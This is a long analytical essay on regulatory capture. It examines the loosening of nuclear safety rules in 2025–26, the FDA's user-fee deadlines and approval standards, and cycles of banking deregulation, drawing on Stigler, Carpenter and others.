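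The agency was also losing staff. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026, whereas the agency had hired nearly 350 people in Biden's last year. The losses were heaviest among long-serving staff and in the teams that handle reactor and nuclear materials safety. An agency without its experienced engineers depends more on what companies tell it, and in Laffont and Tirole's model that dependence gives an industry more influence. The buyouts that about a third of the departing staff took may have helped reactor companies, but the government offered them across all its agencies and did not design them for that purpose.

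The resignation of Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, suggests that the president and the industry did not always want the same thing. Caputo had argued for relaxing safety standards she considered excessive, so an industry that had captured the commission would have had good reason to keep her. Many people in the industry also thought she was a natural ally of the administration. Three people told Camacho that the president's personnel chief made it clear to Caputo at a White House meeting that the energy secretary was in charge of the NRC. Two of Camacho's sources said she went "ballistic" soon afterwards, and she resigned that summer, citing family reasons.

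### The Energy Department's rewritten rules

The gap that Congress left in the 1970s now became important. The NRC normally has to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but the Energy Department can change its internal directives, known as orders, in private and without inviting comments. These orders had mostly governed a few reactors on government land, but the pilot programme extended them to commercial test reactors, including some built elsewhere. This gave builders a second body that could permit their reactors.

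Officials rewrote more than a dozen of the directives in the second half of 2025. NPR obtained copies and found that the rewrite had cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the original text. Seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages became one 23-page order, which omitted the detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. The department dropped a rule that each critical safety system must have its own responsible engineer, and raised the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. It also replaced a prohibition on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with a statement that operators should avoid them.

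Page count is a crude measure of safety, because a rule's length doesn't determine how useful or strict it is. The change from a prohibition to advice is better evidence of a loosening. Cutting text can even make it harder for companies to comply. Hanson told NPR that contractors had known from the old directives how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, warned that companies relying on the shorter versions might break environmental laws that were still in force. The department replied that it had removed only unnecessary burdens and that safety had not suffered.

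The department had shared the new directives with the ten companies in the programme. The public learned of them only when NPR published its story in January 2026, and NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department posted them a month later. The department described the early sharing as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews, although NPR's copies were marked "Approved" on their covers. The companies were the only outsiders who saw the text while it was still easy to change. Regulators have good reason to ask companies whether a rule is workable, but independent experts and people living near the reactors had no chance to point out a dangerous omission. ProPublica's sources said the department had also shut out its own radiation health experts.

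### The NRC's rules of 2026

A commercial plant still needs an NRC licence, so the department's relaxed rules would matter less if the NRC reviewed designs from scratch. But under Order 14300, the NRC is supposed to look only at new risks when the Energy Department or the military has already tested a design. The former chair, David Wright, told senators that Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, had said at a meeting that the NRC would more or less rubber-stamp such designs. Another person familiar with that meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed simultaneous reviews. But ProPublica saw records of a different meeting, at which Cohen told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do".

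The NRC's final rule, issued in 2026, is milder than this. A company may cite an earlier authorisation from the Energy Department or the military as evidence that its safety features work, but it has to explain how the authorisation satisfies the NRC's own requirements and how any change to the design or the site affects safety. Reviewers can still ask hard questions if they are willing to. The rule also allows a safety review done under the Energy Department's shortened directives to support an application for a commercial licence.

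The biggest argument was about radiation. The NRC's rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Since 1971, American plants have therefore had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as well as under a legal limit. In Order 14300, Trump claimed that the model and ALARA lacked a sound scientific basis.

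The NRC published its answer in July 2026. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency defended the linear model as the most appropriate one available and kept the main dose limits, but proposed to drop ALARA. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) sets out the details. Doses are in rem, and Americans receive roughly 300 millirem (0.3 rem) a year from natural sources.

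| | Existing rule | Proposal of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a worker | 5 rem a year | 5 rem a year on average over five years, with up to 10 rem in a single year |
| Limit for a member of the public | 100 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |
| Radioactive releases from a site | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or a higher figure below 100 that the site justifies by cost |
| Doses below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Set precautions at set doses, with cost-benefit tests for anything further |

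The cost-benefit test puts a price on radiation. The NRC's example is $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two. Suppose a $20,000 shield would spare a crew two person-rem. The avoided dose is worth $10,400 at the NRC's price, so the plant could leave the shield out, provided everyone stayed under the dose limit.

The NRC itself estimates that raising the figure for releases from 10 to 25 millirem would increase the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people. That is about one more death for every 2,000 people who received the full amount for all 70 years, although most people near a plant would receive much less. The harm would be spread across many people, as in the cases Olson and Stigler had in mind, and no family could find out whether the rule change had caused a relative's cancer.

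The gains are uneven too. The NRC expects the whole package to save the nuclear industry $9.53 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per power reactor. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist quoted in Nuclear News, calls this "quite small" and thinks it could vanish if workers asked for more pay in return for higher doses. Makers of small reactors have much more to gain from looser radiation rules, because they plan to put them close to workers and the public, and thick shielding is expensive. An Energy Department memo seen by ProPublica used Valar's reactor to argue for higher dose limits and estimated the savings on shielding at $1 million to $2 million per reactor.

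These builders have not got everything they wanted. The Department of Energy has considered a fivefold increase in the public dose limit, and a report from its Idaho laboratory also recommended higher limits, but the NRC proposed to leave the main limits alone. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of partial victory. The NRC also defended a radiation-risk model that the president had told it to reconsider, which suggests that its scientific judgment survived to some extent.

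In 2015 the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA that raised some of the same arguments about excessive cost. It now says that it stands by its earlier reading of the principle but that unclear wording and inconsistent enforcement justify removing it. Meanwhile, studies of large groups of radiation workers have tended to support the linear model. The most obvious difference between the two decisions is that the president ordered a review in 2025. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported that the NRC expected to finalize the change within months.

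### The deadline and the end of the lawsuit

The administration met its July deadline. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026) reports that reactors from Antares Nuclear and Valar reached criticality in June and that one from Deployable Energy followed by 2 July. Deployable's reactor belonged to a separate government programme, but the pilot programme's third reactor, from Aalo Atomics, reached criticality on 4 July, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

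This was faster than experts had expected. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office under Biden, had told NPR that research reactors usually take at least two years to build. The speed supports the builders' complaint that the old process was slower than necessary, but it is little evidence that the new rules are safe. The tests at Valar, Deployable and Aalo were at zero power, meaning that the chain reaction produced almost no heat, whereas many serious accidents involve a hot reactor that loses its cooling. Even if the new rules had raised the chance of a serious accident from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 per reactor each year, four reactors would most likely run for decades without one. It could also be years before small reactors supply much electricity, according to experts interviewed for *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026).

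The lawsuit ended on 1 December 2026 with few formal gains for the companies. According to secwatch.observer's summary of a Deep Fission filing, *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), the parties dismissed the case in a way that bars them from bringing the same claims again. The NRC admitted no fault and kept its authority. It promised to work with Deep Fission in good faith on a route to a licence, but no court can enforce that promise, which guarantees neither a licence nor a date.

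By then the three companies needed the lawsuit much less. Valar had already reached criticality under the Energy Department's programme. Proctor's *DOE Approves Safety Design of Deep Fission's Underground SMR* (2026) reports that the department had approved Deep Fission's safety design in August. World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) reports that the department had approved Last Energy's safety analysis in October. The companies had failed to remove the NRC's authority over their reactors, but they had found another agency that would let them build and test, so their influence was greater than the lawsuit alone suggests.

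### The case for reform

Supporters of the changes have a serious argument. The NRC wrote most of its rules for large water-cooled plants that can power a city, and some of them make little sense for other reactors. A fence of a certain height may be pointless around a reactor deep underground, and requiring a set number of operators per reactor may be wasteful for a cluster of small reactors that share modern controls. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, told Behr that the orders of May 2025 did not change the safety threshold or undermine safety.

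Some critics of how the administration acted agree with part of what it did. Huff told NPR that companies had often applied ALARA more strictly than the word "reasonably" implies, and that the standard was worth reconsidering. Bahadori accepts that people have consistently misread it. Judi Greenwald, who runs the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, said in the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* that many of the summer 2026 proposals would improve licensing. She also asked the NRC to publish its commissioners' votes and its staff's advice, and to explain what its rulemaking steering committee does. Cohen, the Energy Department lawyer, sits on that committee.

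The NRC may not have been the main reason America built so few reactors. Behr notes that the agency licensed 14 large reactors for seven utilities, but only one project, the expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, was finished. It cost up to $35 billion and was seven years late. Amir Afzali, a retired utility executive, told Behr that the NRC was not to blame for this and that the high costs deterred other utilities. If Afzali is right, looser rules will bring fewer new reactors than their supporters expect, and the public will take on extra risk for a smaller benefit. The factory-built designs may turn out differently, since their makers hope to avoid the delays of a giant building site.

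### How much of this was capture

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong. The ADVANCE Act supplies a reasonable one, that the NRC should keep the public safe without limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. Rewriting a fence rule for underground reactors serves that aim, and a clearer version of ALARA might too. The Act itself is hard to call capture, even though the industry welcomed it, because Congress passed it openly and by large majorities.

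The Energy Department's directives look much worse. They clearly moved the rules towards what the builders wanted, and the builders saw them first. That secrecy makes the case look suspicious, but it also makes capture harder to prove. The directives also moved the rules away from the public interest if the cuts made an accident or a theft of nuclear material noticeably more likely. The department says they did not, while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR he was "absolutely worried" about the new reactors.

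The last part of the test requires evidence that the industry's own efforts caused the change, and presidential policy is the obvious rival explanation. Trump wanted to quadruple nuclear output to power AI data centres. He also wanted control of every independent agency, including many that don't matter to reactor companies. That control has sometimes delayed the industry. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule that would regulate fusion less strictly than ordinary reactors, but the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026. Presidential policy explains the firing of Hanson and much of the loss of staff better than capture does.

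But industry can also exert influence through presidential policy. Investors helped to choose the officials, and people familiar with the conversations told ProPublica that the head of at least one reactor start-up had personally recruited candidates for the nuclear policy team of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would include an industry that worked through the president instead of lobbying commissioners. An industry could influence an amendment body in the same way if a single government could dismiss the body's members. By Carpenter and Moss's reasoning, Trump's election counts somewhat against capture, but voters could not see the Energy Department's new directives before officials began using them.

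The companies had the chance to suggest edits to the draft orders of May 2025, but ProPublica does not report which suggestions, if any, Trump's staff accepted. Knowing this would help to separate the two explanations. If the pilot programme or the attack on the radiation rules first appeared in a company's edits, the case for capture would be strong. If both were already in the first draft and the companies only corrected details, they would look more like beneficiaries of a policy Trump had chosen for his own reasons.

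## Medicines: drug makers, patients and the speed of approval

Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A company that applies for approval is asking the FDA to lift a ban on one product, much as a would-be builder would ask an amendment body for an exemption. The FDA has approved more than a thousand new drugs since 1950, so the statistics on loosening are better for medicines than for reactors. Patients often want the ban lifted as badly as the company does.

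### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Before 1962 the rules favoured the applicant. A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States.

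Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill aimed mainly at high prices, and the industry's allies had weakened it badly. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed a stronger bill that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. This was entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's sense, because a scandal overcame an organised industry's opposition. However, Congress left out Kefauver's plan to limit drug patents.

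The law also reversed the status quo default, the rule that applies when no decision is reached. If an overworked FDA failed to act on a drug, the drug now stayed off the market, whereas previously it could be sold.

### Patients and companies both ask for speed

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s objected to how slowly the FDA approved drugs, not to how many it rejected. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, and 70% of new medicines were first approved in another country.

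People with AIDS often had less time to live than the FDA took to review a drug. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and police arrested about 180 of them. Olson's free-rider problem was weaker for these patients than for most of the public, because there were fairly few of them, many knew one another, and each had a life at stake. Like the drug companies, they had a concentrated interest in faster approval.

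Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Carpenter and colleagues describe it as a bargain between the FDA, Congress and interest groups, in which companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and companies and patients got quicker decisions. The FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline of six months for "priority" drugs and twelve months for others, a limit cut to ten in 1997. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

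Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Chamber puts the median today at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, and says that about 70% of new medicines now get their first approval in the United States. The Chamber represents businesses and attributes the increase in speed entirely to the fees, but reviews have clearly become faster.

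The FDA has come to depend on fees from the industries it regulates. Its budget summaries from the mid-2020s show these fees covering nearly half of its total spending and about two thirds of its spending on human drugs. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA has to negotiate new terms with the companies that pay them.

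### Approvals just before the deadline

In 1998 the advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out that a record three drugs had left the market over safety in the previous year, and that pre-approval data had raised serious concerns about all three. Three drugs are too few to show that the deadlines were to blame. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a larger test in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later needed a "black-box" warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

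The FDA disputed the data, and one of its economists, Clark Nardinelli, published a letter in the same journal. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch". He put the raw data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005.

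| | Number of drugs | Serious safety problem later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved just before a deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Approved at other times | 226 | 5% |

That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The correction shrank the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Closing it would take several more errors in the same direction.

The 2011 study covered more years and first tested whether the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour at all. It looked at 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. Under a six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the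 peak moved too, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

Drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning, and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, if they were approved in the last two months before a deadline. These estimates allow for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The result held when Carpenter and colleagues made a comparison with drugs approved after similar lengths of review before 1993, to check whether difficult drugs simply take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. They suspect that hurried reviewers skimp on the last steps, such as writing the label and planning how to manage a drug's risks.

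If Carpenter and colleagues are right, some of the harm fell on the patients who had campaigned for deadlines. But a later warning doesn't prove that the FDA should have kept a drug off the market, and the researchers accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### Reputation as a rival explanation

Large, established drug companies get faster approvals than small ones. By Stigler's reasoning, this would be capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) built a mathematical model to see whether the same pattern could arise if companies had no political influence.

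The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for protecting the public, which the thalidomide decision had made very valuable to the FDA. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, and the damage is hard to undo. Waiting brings more evidence but angers companies and organised patients. The harm observed in trials up to time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μ* × *t* + *σ* × *z*(*t*)

where *μ* is the drug's true danger, *σ* measures how noisy the trials are, and *z*(*t*) is a random term with an average of zero and a variance of *t*. Dividing *X* by *t* gives an estimate of the danger with a typical error of *σ*/√*t*. The regulator must therefore wait four times as long to halve its error, and at some point more waiting isn't worth the complaints.

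Suppose a drug is worth approving if it harms fewer than 13 people a year. A familiar company's drug will harm between 8 and 12. A new company's drug is equally likely to harm 1 or 15, so it looks safer on average. But another trial might show that the new 

company's drug harms 15, while no trial could change the decision about the familiar one. A regulator with no favourites therefore approves the familiar company's drug now and makes the new company wait. In Carpenter's model, this is why companies that submit many applications can expect faster approval, even when their safety record is worse than average.

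In the model, the first drugs for a disease also have an advantage over later and better ones, because patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment. Larger companies tend to be first to market, so they benefit from patients' pressure.

None of this shows that the FDA is free of capture, and Carpenter notes that political influence could add to the same advantages. But it does mean that a list of winners can't settle whether the agency is captured. Reputation is also an uneven safeguard. It made the FDA careful because thalidomide's victims were visible, whereas people who die waiting for a drug rarely make the news. An amendment body guarding against a catastrophe that has never happened would have no comparable disaster to remember, so its members might fear complaints about delay more than the danger.

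### Aduhelm

The strongest recent case for capture at the FDA concerns Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

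In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint (a measurement expected to predict a benefit to patients) and confirm the benefit later. The surrogate was the fall in amyloid. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

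Two committees of the House of Representatives published an investigation in December 2022 into the FDA's review of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and called the process "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and did not keep proper records of all of them. They wrote the advisers' briefing document together, and it played down the doubts of the FDA's own statisticians. The agency switched to accelerated approval late in the review, after the advisers' vote. Biogen had forecast peak revenue of $18 billion a year and set an initial price of $56,000 per patient.

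This nearly passes Carpenter and Moss's test. The law required substantial evidence of a benefit, the FDA's experts found that evidence lacking, and documents show how closely the company worked with the reviewers. But patients were pressing for approval too. The Alzheimer's Association, a charity partly funded by drug companies, campaigned for it, and many families with no link to Biogen wanted any drug that might help. The surrogate was not absurd either. Leqembi, a later drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and won full approval in 2023.

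Biogen persuaded the FDA to approve Aduhelm but sold very little of it. In April 2022 Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued it in January 2024, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Medicare would have paid most of the bill, so it had a concentrated interest in asking whether the drug worked. An amendment body's decision would have no second check like Medicare's unless the founders created one.

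### One trial instead of two

The 1962 law required "substantial evidence", which the FDA took to mean two good trials (STAT, *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Since 1997 the agency has been able to accept one trial with supporting evidence, and most cancer drugs are already approved that way. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, announced in a journal article that this was now the normal standard for all drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

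A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that researchers now understand how most drugs act on the body and can check a result in other ways. They add that repeating a badly designed trial doesn't fix its flaws, and that each extra trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years.

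The importance of the second trial depends on how many candidate drugs don't work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 90 | 81 |
| Working drugs that fail | 10 | 19 |
| Useless drugs that pass | About 23 | Fewer than 1 |

With one trial and no other evidence, a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless, but requiring a second trial keeps nine working drugs from patients. If half of the 1,000 candidates worked, under 3% of the drugs that pass one trial would be useless. So the new standard is reasonable for drugs with strong supporting evidence and risky for drugs that are unlikely to work.

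The FDA accepts this in its detailed draft of June 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient where a drug already seemed unlikely to work, and could be relaxed where other evidence is strong. The FDA also prefers measuring how patients fare to relying on surrogates, which would make another approval like Aduhelm's a little harder. But the firm thinks the draft may leave the FDA having to justify asking for a second trial. Aduhelm shows the risk, because one of its two trials failed, and nobody would have seen that result if Biogen had run only the successful one.

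Makary told STAT that the idea of a single-trial default came up in meetings with industry and had the support of the FDA's scientific staff. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that the policy had pushed out at least one senior official. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA leaders criticised how the agency developed and announced it. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) argues that the policy will probably change little, because the FDA was often accepting one trial already. Prasad and Makary reply that people tend to stick with a default. That seems right, and it also gives an industry a reason to want to choose the default.

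Other changes have made approval faster for particular companies or diseases. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for products that serve national priorities, promising holders a decision within one or two months. A voucher is worth more to its holder if rivals still have to wait most of a year, so it resembles the single-company exemption that a would-be builder should want most. In February 2026 the agency proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to people with rare genetic conditions, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Some of these conditions affect too few people for an ordinary trial, so requiring one would amount to a permanent ban on treatments for them.

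Makary resigned in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Trump picked Heidi Overton, a White House health adviser, as the next commissioner.

### Negotiating the next fees

The current fee law expires in September 2027, and the FDA has already agreed draft terms with the industry for 2028 to 2032. The talks took 127 sessions, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). The FDA's public list, *PDUFA VIII*, shows 57 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer groups and other outsiders.

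The companies negotiated the deal, while the outsiders could comment on it. Minutes published by the FDA (2026) show that some participants at a meeting in April 2026 worried that speed was getting more attention than safety. They objected that independent researchers could not attend technical meetings between the FDA and companies about Sentinel, the agency's system for monitoring drugs already on sale. They also wanted the deal to include a measure of whether the fees were making drugs safer for patients as well as speeding up approval.

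Companies won at least one concession, though it concerned money and had little to do with safety. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for holding a drug's first human trial abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for holding the trial in the United States. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains that the discount became a 50% cut in the application fee in the published draft.

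One new term would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This might make drugs safer, because reviewers would have an alternative to a rushed approval. Congress is due to receive the final terms by 15 January 2027. It can rewrite them, but if it fails to pass a law in time, the FDA loses the fees that pay for most of its drug reviewers. That gives legislators a strong reason to accept whatever the industry and the agency have agreed on.

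### Who loses from delay

A drug company that lobbies for faster approval wants to make money sooner, but it is also asking for something that many sick people need. Some patients, like the AIDS activists, can ask for it themselves, but most of the people who would benefit can't, because they don't know that they will fall ill or that a company has a drug that would help. Their interest in speed is as diffuse as the public's interest in safety, and the company may be the only organised party that represents it.

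Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 5,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people before the FDA withdraws it, and that another year of trials would show which is true. On average, waiting for the trials allows 4,500 deaths and prevents 200. A regulator who approves the drug now is serving the public, even if the company paid for the entire advertising campaign for approval.

The same could be true of a banned technology that promised cures or cheap energy. But the example depends on the FDA being able to take a bad drug off the market after 2,000 deaths. If the 10% risk were instead an engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people, waiting a year would save 10 million lives on average, and a later vote by the amendment body could not undo the virus's release.

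## Banking: rules loosened in good years and tightened after crises

American banking rules have been loosened and tightened several times. Congress writes strict rules after a crisis, while voters are angry, and relaxes them once banks are profitable and the crisis seems distant. Banks have a concentrated interest in lighter rules, while the interest in stricter ones is spread among the people who pay for a crisis, many of whom have never dealt with the banks that failed.

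### Private derivatives and the law of 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. By the late 1990s banks arranged most derivatives privately instead of trading them on an exchange. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper in which she asked whether this private market needed new rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the central bank, which also supervises banks), publicly opposed her the same day. Congress then temporarily barred the CFTC from acting.

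The industry argued that legal uncertainty would drive the business to London. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives between large firms from CFTC regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. Congress attached the Act to a huge year-end spending bill, and few voters heard of it. This was client politics in Wilson's sense, with a large benefit for a few banks and a small, unnoticed risk for everyone else.

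One of these contracts, the credit default swap, works like insurance on a loan. The seller collects a regular fee and pays out if the borrower defaults, but sellers did not have to hold reserves as insurers do. The insurance group AIG sold swaps on about $79 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. When those securities lost value in 2008, AIG's customers demanded collateral that the company did not have. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion that September. The government's commitments reached $182 billion, although it later recovered the money with a profit.

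The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to the crisis, but four of its ten members dissented from its report. The CFTC had already exempted most swaps in 1993, so the law mainly stopped anyone from tightening the rules later. AIG also lost about $20 billion by lending out securities owned by its insurance subsidiaries, which state regulators supervised. A regulated derivatives market would probably have made AIG's collapse less likely, but the underlying mortgages would still have been bad.

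The officials who opposed Born seem to have believed what they said. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that he had been wrong to expect banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Their opposition looks more like what Kwak calls cultural capture than a bargain with the industry.

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act required most standard swaps to go through clearing houses, which collect collateral from both sides. It also required banks to move their riskier derivatives out of the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's suggestions appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to weaken that provision. Congress weakened it in December 2014, again in a year-end spending bill.

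### Lenders that lobbied

Mortgage lenders also spent heavily on lobbying before the crisis. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) matched two sets of federal records to see whether lobbying was linked to risky lending. One covers about 90% of American mortgage lending, by almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. The other lists what companies spent on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, which let the researchers identify lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules. These lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars on such lobbying between 1999 and 2006.

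The average mortgage was 1.97 times the borrower's income. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans than other lenders, by about 0.15 times the borrower's income, or $7,500 for somebody earning $50,000. The comparison controlled for each lender's size, its market share, whether it specialised in riskier borrowers, and conditions in each city in each year. Lenders that lobbied only on other financial matters, such as the security of personal information, did not make larger loans, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from lobbying in general.

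When several states passed laws against predatory lending during these years, the lenders that lobbied cut their loan sizes more than other lenders did. This suggests that the lobbying lenders had been making riskier loans.

In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in cities where the lobbying lenders had gained market share fastest. Where that growth was one standard deviation higher, the share of loans that were late was almost 1.5 percentage points higher. In the month that the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, lobbying lenders' stock lost about 37% more than other lenders' stock, after adjusting for the market's fall. It gained 27% when the government announced its bailout. Lobbying lenders were also about 7 percentage points more likely to receive bailout money, which went to under 1% of all lenders.

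Igan and colleagues do not claim that lobbying caused the risky lending, because a lender that already makes risky loans has more to lose from strict rules and so more reason to lobby. They tried to account for this by using each lender's distance from Washington, since a nearby company can lobby more cheaply. The link between lobbying lenders' growth and late payments remained, but a company's location could affect its business in other ways.

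The study provides less evidence on whether lobbying changed the rules. It found that 93% of the bills to tighten lending rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but that failure rate is not unusual, because Congress enacts only about one bill in twenty on any subject. *Three's Company*, a companion study, gives more direct evidence. It found that legislators were more likely to switch to supporting deregulation when the affected firms spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions. This is also a correlation, and firms may spend their money on legislators who are already wavering.

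Lenders that lobbied increased the share of loans they sold to investors faster than other lenders did, although lenders who thought their loans were safe should have wanted to keep them. The lobbying lenders also relaxed their standards most between 2005 and 2007, when the housing market was showing signs of trouble. This evidence makes it less likely that they lobbied because they honestly thought their loans were safe, but some may have.

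### Choosing a regulator

A bank could also get lighter supervision without any change in the law. American banks can choose between several kinds of charter, and the charter determines the regulator. Some regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank switches to another regulator.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. The largest of these, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue. In 2003 the OTS director posed for photographers with a chainsaw and a stack of regulations, next to bank lobbyists holding garden shears. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, switched to OTS supervision in March 2007. The OTS also supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned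 a small savings bank.

In 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America. The Dodd-Frank Act later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The agency's record probably makes weak supervision look more harmful than it was, because savings institutions specialise in mortgages and would have suffered in a housing crash under any regulator. Countrywide had also made many of its worst loans before it switched to OTS supervision.

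A comparison between counties gives better evidence. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. State-chartered banks and independent lenders still had to obey those laws. Within states that had such laws, the economists Di Maggio and Kermani compared the counties where national banks were most common with those where they were least common. They found that the exemption raised annual lending by 11% to 15%.

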